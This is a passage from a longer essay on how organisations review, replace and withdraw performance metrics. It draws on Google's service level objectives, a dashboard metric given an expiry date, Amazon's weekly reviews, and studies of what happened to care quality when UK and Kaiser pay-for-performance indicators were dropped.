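Some software teams write a review date into the document that sets a service level objective, the level of reliability an online service should reach. In a worked example in Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a mobile phone game receives 3,663,253 requests in four weeks and handles 97.123% of them successfully. The team rounds this down and sets an objective of 97%. The remaining 3%, or 109,897 requests, can fail without missing the objective, and this allowance is called the "error budget". If the service uses it up, the team may have to stop releasing new features until reliability recovers.

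Google tells teams to record who wrote and approved an objective, where its numbers came from and when someone should next review it. A team new to this should probably review an objective every month. Once the objective has proved appropriate, quarterly or less frequent reviews may be enough.

At the review, the team compares the metric with other evidence of customers' experience, such as known outages and support tickets. On one day in Google's example, the service received 40 tickets but lost none of its error budget, so the metric may have missed a problem that customers cared about. On another day, it lost 10% of the budget but received only five tickets, so the metric may have counted a problem that hardly bothered them. The team can then change the target or measure closer to the customer, for instance on the customer's phone instead of the server.

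Google advises teams that miss an objective to loosen it if customers are happy anyway. This makes sense if the evidence of satisfaction comes from outside the team, because otherwise the team could use it to excuse poor work. A service that meets its objective while customers are unhappy usually needs a stricter one. Product managers, developers and the staff who run the service all have to agree on the objective, which makes it harder for one group to adjust it for its own convenience.

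*Example SLO Document* (Thurgood, 2018) has an approval date of 20 February 2018 and a "revisit date" of 1 February 2019. Some of its figures come from four weeks of measurements, and Thurgood simply picked the others. According to the document, nobody has yet checked whether the figures correlate strongly with users' experience, and a footnote explains that future readers need to know this. The disclosure is useful, but Google's own advice is to hold the first review of a new and untested objective after about a month, and this one was scheduled for about eleven months after approval.

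Many teams don't review their metrics regularly. McCoy and Forsgren surveyed 572 professionals for *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* (2020) and found that 46% used service level objectives. Of these users, 14% reviewed their objectives at least monthly and 32% quarterly. Another 46% did so rarely, when someone asked or saw a need, and 9% never did. Some may not have reached their first review, since 44% had adopted the practice within the past year. Still, the survey provides figures, for one field, to go with Kennerley and Neely's impression that few organisations update their measures systematically. A schedule was the most common prompt for a review. Only 20% of users said that customers' behaviour had prompted one, and 12% said that exceeding an error budget had.

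McCoy and Forsgren also describe a metric whose excellent results caused trouble. Chubby, an internal service that helps Google's other systems coordinate, failed so rarely that engineers began to build systems that could not work without it, and the public noticed when it did fail. The near-perfect score hadn't shown what would happen in a failure. To find out, Google began causing small outages on purpose in any quarter when real failures hadn't brought Chubby's availability below its target.

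### A dashboard metric that expired

Adrian Howard, in *The Benefits of Setting Expiry Dates for Dashboard Metrics*, gives a rare account of a metric reaching its expiry date. His team had tracked it for eighteen months as a proxy for what he calls only "Something We Care About". It helped them spot opportunities to improve. They were exploring some of these in the six months before the expiry date, and the results got better every month.

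Howard's team dropped a metric that was still improving. stdlib's *Give Your Metrics an Expiry Date*, a summary of Howard's post, explains that the metric was still green but no longer gave the team new insight or helped them decide what to do. This differs from the plateau Roger described on Commoncog's forum. Howard's metric seems to have lost its use because the team had already learned what it could from it.

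The improvement is unlikely to be luck. If the monthly figures were independent noise, seven of them would fall in steadily improving order about once in 5,040 tries. If each figure instead built on the last and was equally likely to go up or down, six improvements in a row would happen once in 64 tries. But an improvement in the proxy doesn't prove that the underlying result improved. The expiry date also couldn't have caused gains that came before it, though it did lead the team to ask whether the metric was still worth watching.

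Reviewing a dashboard metric every eighteen months is reasonable if no bonus depends on it. With the helpdesk's review effort and failure rate, the interval formula gives eighteen months when a failed metric wastes about nine person-days a year.

### How the four practices compare

| Practice | Interval | What prompts a decision | Who decides | What happens to a failed metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
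| Amazon's Weekly Business Review | Weekly | Teams push an input and the output doesn't respond | Senior managers, using data that finance has certified | They redefine it or drop it |
| *The Great Game of Business* | Two or three months for a contest, usually a year for the critical number | The contest or the year ends | Managers, with help from staff | The reward ends, and the company chooses a new weakness to work on |
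| Service level objectives | Monthly at first, then quarterly or less often | The review date, or a mismatch with customers' complaints | Product managers, developers and operations staff | They change the target or the way they measure |
| Howard's dashboard metric | Eighteen months | The expiry date | The team | It leaves the dashboard |

Amazon and Google keep a metric until someone changes or removes it, while Stack's contests and Howard's metric have expiry dates. Each approach suits the metric's purpose, because a service level objective is partly an alarm, whereas a contest or a dashboard number may exist only to help people find improvements.

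Weekly review is worthwhile only when mistakes cause large losses. If thirty executives look at a graph for eight seconds each and its owner spends ten minutes preparing, the review takes 14 person-minutes. With the helpdesk's failure rate, the interval formula gives a weekly review if acting on a failed metric wastes about 315 person-days a year. Amazon could easily lose that much by filling warehouses with unwanted goods. The helpdesk, which would lose 40 person-days, should leave the weekly check to the metric's owner and bring managers together less often.

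### Who tells the success stories

Most of these accounts come from people who developed the practices or help others adopt them. Bryar and Carr run a consultancy that introduces companies to the Weekly Business Review. Chin worked with Bryar to explain it to clients and credits him for his knowledge of it. Stack's company sells training in its method. They may all be right, and insiders know details that an outside researcher would struggle to learn, but they have little reason to look for companies where their methods failed.

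Even a review method that does nothing will have success stories. If 200 companies adopt it and a quarter of them would have had a good year anyway, 50 can truthfully report that they adopted it and prospered. Amazon's fourth-quarter sales rose by 44% in 2000, the season before its weekly review began, so the review alone can't explain the company's later growth. Bryar teaches only executives who are fully committed. That is understandable, since the work is hard and Chin needed months to see results, but it means that Bryar's clients are unusually determined and might have improved with another method.

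Bryar and Carr report a failure inside Amazon that may be the most informative case. A large software group held weekly reviews that kept growing in attendance and number of metrics. People met every anomaly with accusing questions, and some seemed to talk at length so that time would run out before their own figures came up. Many of the processes weren't yet stable enough to measure usefully, so teams investigated random fluctuations. Bryar and Carr think the leaders should have limited attendance, deleted irrelevant metrics and made it safe to discuss mistakes. The format isn't enough by itself, since this group belonged to the same company and held the same kind of meeting.

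A company with twenty helpdesks could run a fairer test. It could choose ten at random to review their metrics on set dates for a year, let the other ten carry on as before, and compare how many customers had to call back about the same problem. With only ten sites in each group, the test would reliably detect only a large difference, about 1.3 times the standard deviation between sites. Comparing each site with its own results from the previous year and running the test for longer would both remove some noise.

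## What happens when a metric is changed or withdrawn

A review can end in five ways. Suppose a helpdesk pays its staff a bonus for answering calls within thirty seconds, and for a year they have done so for 97% of calls.

| Decision | What the helpdesk does | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | It carries on with the metric and the bonus | The figure still changes decisions, or the bonus still improves the service at a reasonable cost |
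| Repair the definition | It stops counting calls that go straight on hold | The metric has a specific fault that someone can fix |
| Replace | It pays for problems solved on the first call instead | Another metric tracks the goal better |
| Stop paying but keep watching | It ends the bonus and keeps the count | There is little left to gain, but a fall would matter |
| Withdraw | It ends the bonus and the count | Nobody would act on the figure, even if it fell |

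The last two are easy to confuse because the bonus ends in both cases, but a company that also stops counting can't find out what effect the bonus had.

### An early warning from California

When British negotiators agreed to drop eight indicators from family doctors' Quality and Outcomes Framework, there was little research on what doctors do once a payment stops. *The impact of removing financial incentives from clinical quality indicators* (Lester, Schmittdiel and colleagues, 2010) examines this question at Kaiser Permanente, a health care organisation in northern California. From 1999 to 2007, Kaiser paid 35 of its medical centres for meeting targets and sometimes moved the money from one indicator to another.

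While Kaiser paid the centres for checking diabetic patients' eyes, the share of patients checked rose from 84.9% to 88.1% over five years. Four years after Kaiser stopped paying, the share was 80.5%. Cervical cancer screening rose slightly, from 77.4% to 78.0%, while the centres were paid for it, then fell to 74.3% over five years without the payment. The screening rate began to rise again when Kaiser brought the payment back in 2006.

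Kaiser had moved the money partly because the rates of eye checks and cervical screening were both fairly high and the payments no longer seemed to be raising them. Apparently the payments had been keeping the rates from falling. However, the study had no comparison group, and when Kaiser ended the payment for eye checks, it also stopped sending centres lists of patients due for one. It kept the reminders for cervical screening, which fell more slowly, so the lists may have mattered as well as the money.

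### Three British studies

The first British results were more reassuring. The national database stopped tracking an indicator once its payment ended, so Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues reconstructed the figures from patients' records at 644 practices in *Withdrawing performance indicators* (2014). They could do this reliably for eight indicators, two of which lost their payment in April 2006 and six in April 2011.

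The researchers estimated how practices would have performed on each of the six indicators in 2011–12 if payment had continued, based on the previous three years and on similar indicators that still earned payment. Five showed no significant difference from the estimate, but cholesterol testing for heart patients was 1.2 percentage points lower than expected. The two older indicators had barely changed in six years. Lithium testing rose from 91.1% to 92.5%, and flu vaccination for people with asthma stayed between 78% and 79%, even though the Framework had dropped that indicator because of new doubts about whether the vaccine helped them.

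In an editorial on the study, *What happens when pay for performance stops?*, Guthrie and Morales (2014) saw no evidence of serious harm "so far" but wanted future changes evaluated. A much larger change came that year, when the Framework lost 40 indicators that had accounted for 35% of its payments, according to *Modelling the cost-effectiveness of pay-for-performance in primary care in the UK*. Most of the money went into a fixed payment for each registered patient, so practices as a group kept most of the income without having to earn it through those indicators.

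*Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) used records from 2,819 English practices for 2010 to 2017 to compare 12 indicators that stopped earning practices a payment in 2014 with six that continued to earn one. Recorded performance fell on all 12 in the first year and changed little on the other six. Records of lifestyle advice for patients with high blood pressure fell by 62.3 percentage points, and records of thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid fell by 12.1 points.

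Scotland went further and abolished the whole scheme in April 2016, to reduce paperwork and give doctors more time for patients. It kept collecting data on some indicators for three years, while England kept paying. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) could therefore compare 16 indicators across nearly all practices in both countries. Relative to England, Scotland's recorded performance was significantly lower on 12 of the 16 indicators after one year and on 10 after three years.

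The size of the fall varied widely between measures. After three years, the gap was 40.2 points for care plans for people with severe mental illness, 22.8 points for diabetic foot checks, and between 10 and 19 points for blood pressure control, depending on the patients' condition. Flu vaccination and anti-clotting drugs showed no significant difference.

### Why the studies disagree

Most of the indicators in the 2014 study had lost their direct payment but were still rewarded indirectly. The Framework continued to pay practices for controlling patients' blood pressure and counted a patient without a recent reading as a failure, so practices had to keep taking readings to earn that money. Scotland also ended the payment for control, and its recorded results fell.

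This explanation fits flu vaccination for asthma patients less well. Practices were not paid for vaccinating about two-thirds of these patients, who were too young to qualify by age and had no other qualifying illness, yet the vaccination rate held. It also held up fairly well in Scotland. Some activities apparently continue without payment, perhaps in this case because practices run a flu campaign every autumn anyway.

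Changes in record-keeping explain another part of the disagreement. Suppose a practice has 100 patients with high blood pressure, records a reading for 95 of them, and finds it under control in 85% of those. Its reported rate, which counts all 100 patients, is 81%. If it then records readings for only 80 patients, with the same share under control, the rate falls to 68%. This 13-point fall is about as large as the drop in Scotland, even though no patient's blood pressure has changed.

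A doctor may still have taken the missing readings. Morales and colleagues point out that a doctor can type a reading into the notes as ordinary text, where other staff will see it but the indicator won't count it. A missing care plan record is even harder to interpret, because the payment required only a tick in a box. A 40-point fall in ticks probably includes some patients who lost a useful plan and some who lost only the tick.

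Laboratory results and prescriptions are better evidence because they enter the record automatically. Thyroid testing in England fell by 12 points, which is hard to explain except by doctors ordering fewer tests. In Scotland, the share of diabetic patients who met the loosest of three blood sugar limits fell by 5 points relative to England. The use of anti-clotting drugs fell by 1.4 points relative to England, which was not statistically significant. Morales and colleagues concluded that withdrawal probably had small negative effects on the care patients actually received. The thyroid figure suggests that the effect wasn't always small, but the falls of 40 and 60 points almost certainly overstate the harm.

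### Small gains and large losses

*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme, 11 of which had enough data for a common analysis. It compared each indicator with the level expected from its earlier trend. The table gives the median difference in percentage points.

| Type of indicator | One and three years after payment began | One and three years after payment ended |
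|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks, such as measuring blood pressure | +5.8, +0.6 | −16.0, −18.0 |
| Complex tasks, such as diabetic foot screening | +24.3, +10.1 | −36.6, −46.1 |
| Results, such as controlled blood pressure | +2.6, −0.7 | −8.0, −12.7 |
| Treatments, such as flu vaccination | +3.8, +3.2 | −3.2, −2.8 |
| All indicators | +6.1, +0.7 | −10.7, −12.8 |

Three years after payment began, only 40 of 72 indicators were above their earlier trend. The loss after payment was removed (nearly 13 points) was much larger than the gain after it began (less than one point), partly because the two columns cover different indicators. Where Ho and colleagues could match similar indicators, the median gain was 1.4 points after three years and the median loss was 3.9.

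Measuring change against the previous trend also partly explains why the loss when a payment ends can look larger than the gain when it begins. Suppose practices carry out a test for 70% of patients, and the share has been rising by four points a year. The trend predicts 82% after three years. If practices reach 83% with the payment, the measured gain is one point. If the share then stays at 83% until the payment ends and drops back to 70%, the measured loss is 13 points, because the trend before the drop was flat.

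How much the payment achieved in this example depends on whether the early rise would have continued without it. If not, the payment's benefit was far more than one point. If the rise would have continued, the later fall must have another cause. Doctors may have come to see the test as something they did for money, or a practice may have organised its clinics and staff around earning the payment. The British data can't show whether the rise would have continued, because every practice started receiving the payments at the same time.

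The review doesn't provide much independent confirmation of the falls. The studies of England in 2014 and Scotland in 2016 together covered 28 indicators, so they probably supply most of the review's 31 withdrawn indicators. The review also discusses the stable indicators from the 2014 study separately and seems to leave them out of its medians. Two randomised trials that Ho and colleagues cite, on blood pressure care in the United States and chlamydia testing in Australia, provide more useful confirmation. In both, the improvement faded after the payment stopped.

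A fall in an indicator may still do little harm to the goal. After the Framework began, deaths from the conditions it covered did not decline faster than expected. But by the third year, hospital admissions that good primary care can prevent had fallen by about 8% relative to other admissions, although other policies may have contributed. Kath Checkland, a professor of health policy, wrote that there was "no need to panic" about Scotland, because nobody had shown that paying family doctors by results works in the long run or is worth the cost (Medical Xpress' *Ending GP performance pay in Scotland linked to decline in quality* (2023)).

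### Ending a payment without losing sight of the result

As with the British indicators, the helpdesk's 97% may last only as long as the bonus. The company can find out by ending the bonus and continuing to collect the figure.

Withdrawing an indicator can be the right decision even if performance falls. The indicator for testing heart patients' cholesterol was worth up to £890 a year to the average practice, and ending it reduced testing by about 2.6 tests per practice. The Framework had therefore been paying roughly £340 for each extra test. It could almost certainly have spent the money better, although the drop in testing was small partly because practices still earned money for controlling cholesterol.

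Lester and colleagues suggest that payers reduce a payment in steps, monitor the results, and perhaps decide in advance how large a fall in performance would trigger a review and possibly restoration of the payment. The trigger is the most valuable part, because without one, managers can explain away each small decline. Reducing the payment in steps is gentler on staff, but each step causes a smaller fall, which takes much longer to detect.

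A company with many sites can learn more by ending the bonus at a random half of them. Bruce Guthrie, one of the researchers on the 2018 study, proposed something similar for doctors' payments in the interview *What Happens When Pay for Performance Incentives Are Withdrawn?* For example, the company could end the bonus at ten of its twenty helpdesks and check 250 calls at every site before and after. If sampling is the main source of noise, the company would detect a fall from 97% to 95% about four times in five.

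Call data should come from the telephone system, not staff logs. Otherwise the company will run into the British problem, where a figure can drop because people have stopped recording what they do.

One review isn't enough, because although most of the British declines appeared within a year, eye checks at Kaiser fell for four years in a row. The helpdesk could review the effects after three months, one year and two years, and then decide whether the count itself is still worth keeping.

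A mistaken change to a metric can often be reversed if someone notices it. Kaiser's cervical screening is one example. *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks* (Matias, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) reports another. Checks of weight, cholesterol and alcohol use among people with serious mental illness changed immediately when the Framework removed the payments, and again when it restored them.

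Other support may also help preserve a gain. Morales and colleagues describe a trial of alcohol screening that compared short-term payments with training. Only the benefit of training remained after nine months. In three other studies where quality was maintained after payments ended, the payments had been part of a wider improvement programme.

### What frequent change costs

Frequently replacing metrics gives staff less time to learn how to game each one, but it also removes much of what makes a metric useful, including the ability to compare one year with the next.

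The Framework's limit for blood sugar control in diabetes, for example, was 7.4% in the first two years, then 7.5%, then 7%, then 7.5% again. When control was 2.1 points below expectation in 2011–12, Kontopantelis and colleagues thought the changes in definition were probably part of the reason. Nobody could say how much of the shortfall was due to patients' health. The Scottish study could use only 16 of 25 candidate indicators, partly because the two countries had begun to define some of them differently.

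Replacing the metric every quarter would be worse, because the helpdesk would never have enough data to tell whether follow-up calls bring in two more renewals a week. That takes about 13 weeks of data on each side of a change.

An overlap solves part of this problem. If the old metric reads 97% and the new one 75% for the same weeks, the 22-point drop clearly comes from the change in definition. Medicare's measure of complications after planned hip and knee replacements is an extreme example. In 2025 Medicare added patients from private Medicare plans to the measure and shortened the measurement period from three years to two. Quality Reporting Center's *Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program* (2026) shows that from fiscal 2027 to 2029 one Medicare programme will use this new version while another uses the original. The programme using the original will move to an intermediate version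 in 2030 and to the new one only in 2033.

The law requires Medicare to publish results for the updated measure for at least a year before using it in that second programme, which affects hospitals' pay. The delay is fair to hospitals, but they will have to explain two complication rates for the same operations. For most companies, one quarter of overlap between the old and new measures would be enough.

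Staff also have to learn what a new metric counts, and someone has to change the software and reports. The blog post *How to avoid picking terrible metrics* recommends letting metrics expire so that they don't become goals in themselves, but warns that changing them too often can "make things feel chaotic". As a compromise, it suggests using a similar but not identical metric each quarter. This keeps the work familiar, but it still breaks the time series, and staff can keep using any trick that works on both versions. The American training centres moved their attention to each new measurement date, which suggests that people can adapt to a revised metric fairly quickly.

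Frequent changes also give managers more chances to choose whichever metric makes them look best. If a manager can pick from ten unrelated metrics that contain only noise, the best of them will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above its usual level. It will probably fall back the next year, and the manager can then propose another replacement. To prevent this, the company should choose the new metric before anyone sees its current value, and keep publishing the old one for a while.

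### Alternatives to replacing a metric

Making a metric harder to game may let an organisation keep it longer. In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) discusses ways to do this, including using several metrics at once, secrecy, randomisation and choosing the criteria afterwards. Manheim argues from examples and does not test the methods against each other.

Using several metrics together can offset the faults of each. In the earlier model of effort, a helpdesk that rewarded only answering speed got work worth 1 to the company, when the best possible was 5. Suppose it adds a second metric, the number of callers who don't need to ring back. Each unit of effort on solving problems adds 4 to this metric, and effort on speed adds nothing. Rewarding only the second metric would produce work worth 4, because staff would neglect speed. Basing half the reward on each metric would produce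 work worth 4.75.

This works because the two metrics err in opposite directions. Manheim warns that extra metrics don't help if people can exploit them all in the same way, as when pupils who cheat in mathematics can also cheat in science. Someone also has to work out how people might game each added metric, and staff with ten metrics may not know what to work on.

Examinations rely on **secrecy**. Pupils know the syllabus but not the questions, so they have to study all of it. Staff judged by a secret metric still need to know the goal, or they have nothing to aim at. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because people can infer what counts from who gets rewarded. Manheim therefore considers secret metrics most useful when an organisation uses them once and then changes them, which brings back the drawbacks of replacement. The helpdesk could avoid some of those drawbacks by telling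 staff that it will judge recorded calls on whether they solved the problem, but not which calls it will check.

Randomising which metric counts makes gaming less profitable. Suppose a helpdesk has targets for answering speed, repeat calls and customer satisfaction, and picks one of the three at random after the quarter ends to decide a £300 bonus. A trick that only improves speed then earns £100 on average, while work that meets all three targets still earns £300. However, someone who made a real improvement in only one area has a two-in-three chance of getting nothing, and is likely to find that unfair. An equal draw also gives no extra weight to the metric that matters most to the company.

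**Choosing the criteria afterwards** makes gaming risky, because staff don't know which numbers will count and the person choosing can ignore any that look manipulated. But it also lets managers pick flattering metrics or reward their friends. Manheim suggests having an uninvolved third party make the choice, and only by dropping or reweighting parts of a list that everyone has seen in advance. Even then, staff get feedback too late to change what they do.

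For most companies, the best combination is probably two or three metrics with different weaknesses, plus an unannounced sample. Staff can understand it, and nobody's pay depends on a random draw. Manheim also points out that an organisation can use a measurement for feedback without attaching a reward, for example to find strong performers who could mentor weaker ones.

These methods make gaming harder but don't prevent drift, so metrics still need reviews. Manheim's design process ends with setting a date or interval for re-evaluation and naming triggers for an earlier one.

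### Metrics that end for other reasons

Medicare's hospital rule for fiscal 2026, dated 31 July 2025 (CMS, *FY 2026 IPPS Final Rule Home Page*, 2025), removed four measures from the Inpatient Quality Reporting Program. The first covered hospitals' commitment to health equity. The second covered screening patients for social problems that affect health, such as unstable housing, and the third was the share of screened patients who had such problems. The fourth was the share of health care staff vaccinated against Covid-19.

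Medicare said it removed the three equity and social measures because of cost, according to the American Society of Hematology. Some commenters on the rule objected that the screenings gave "critical insights into patient needs". Both sides could be right, since a screening can be useful to a patient and still cost more than Medicare thinks it is worth. That judgement can change with a government's priorities, even if the metric works as well as before.

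Saturation probably does not explain the removals. The share of patients found to have a social problem depends more on the patients than on the hospital, so there is no top score for good hospitals to reach. Medicare also removed the four equivalent measures from its programme for psychiatric hospitals (Federal Register, 2025), which suggests a general policy change rather than a response to hospitals' scores.

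For the vaccination measure, changed circumstances may well have played a part. The United States had ended its Covid-19 public health emergency in May 2023. The same hospital rule stopped excluding certain patients with Covid-19 from seven other measures, so Medicare was beginning to treat the disease as an ordinary part of hospital care.

The removal applied retroactively to data for calendar year 2024, which had ended seven months before the rule came out. Hospitals had therefore already collected a full year of figures that Medicare no longer required. They could still use the results, for example to decide whether they needed another social worker.
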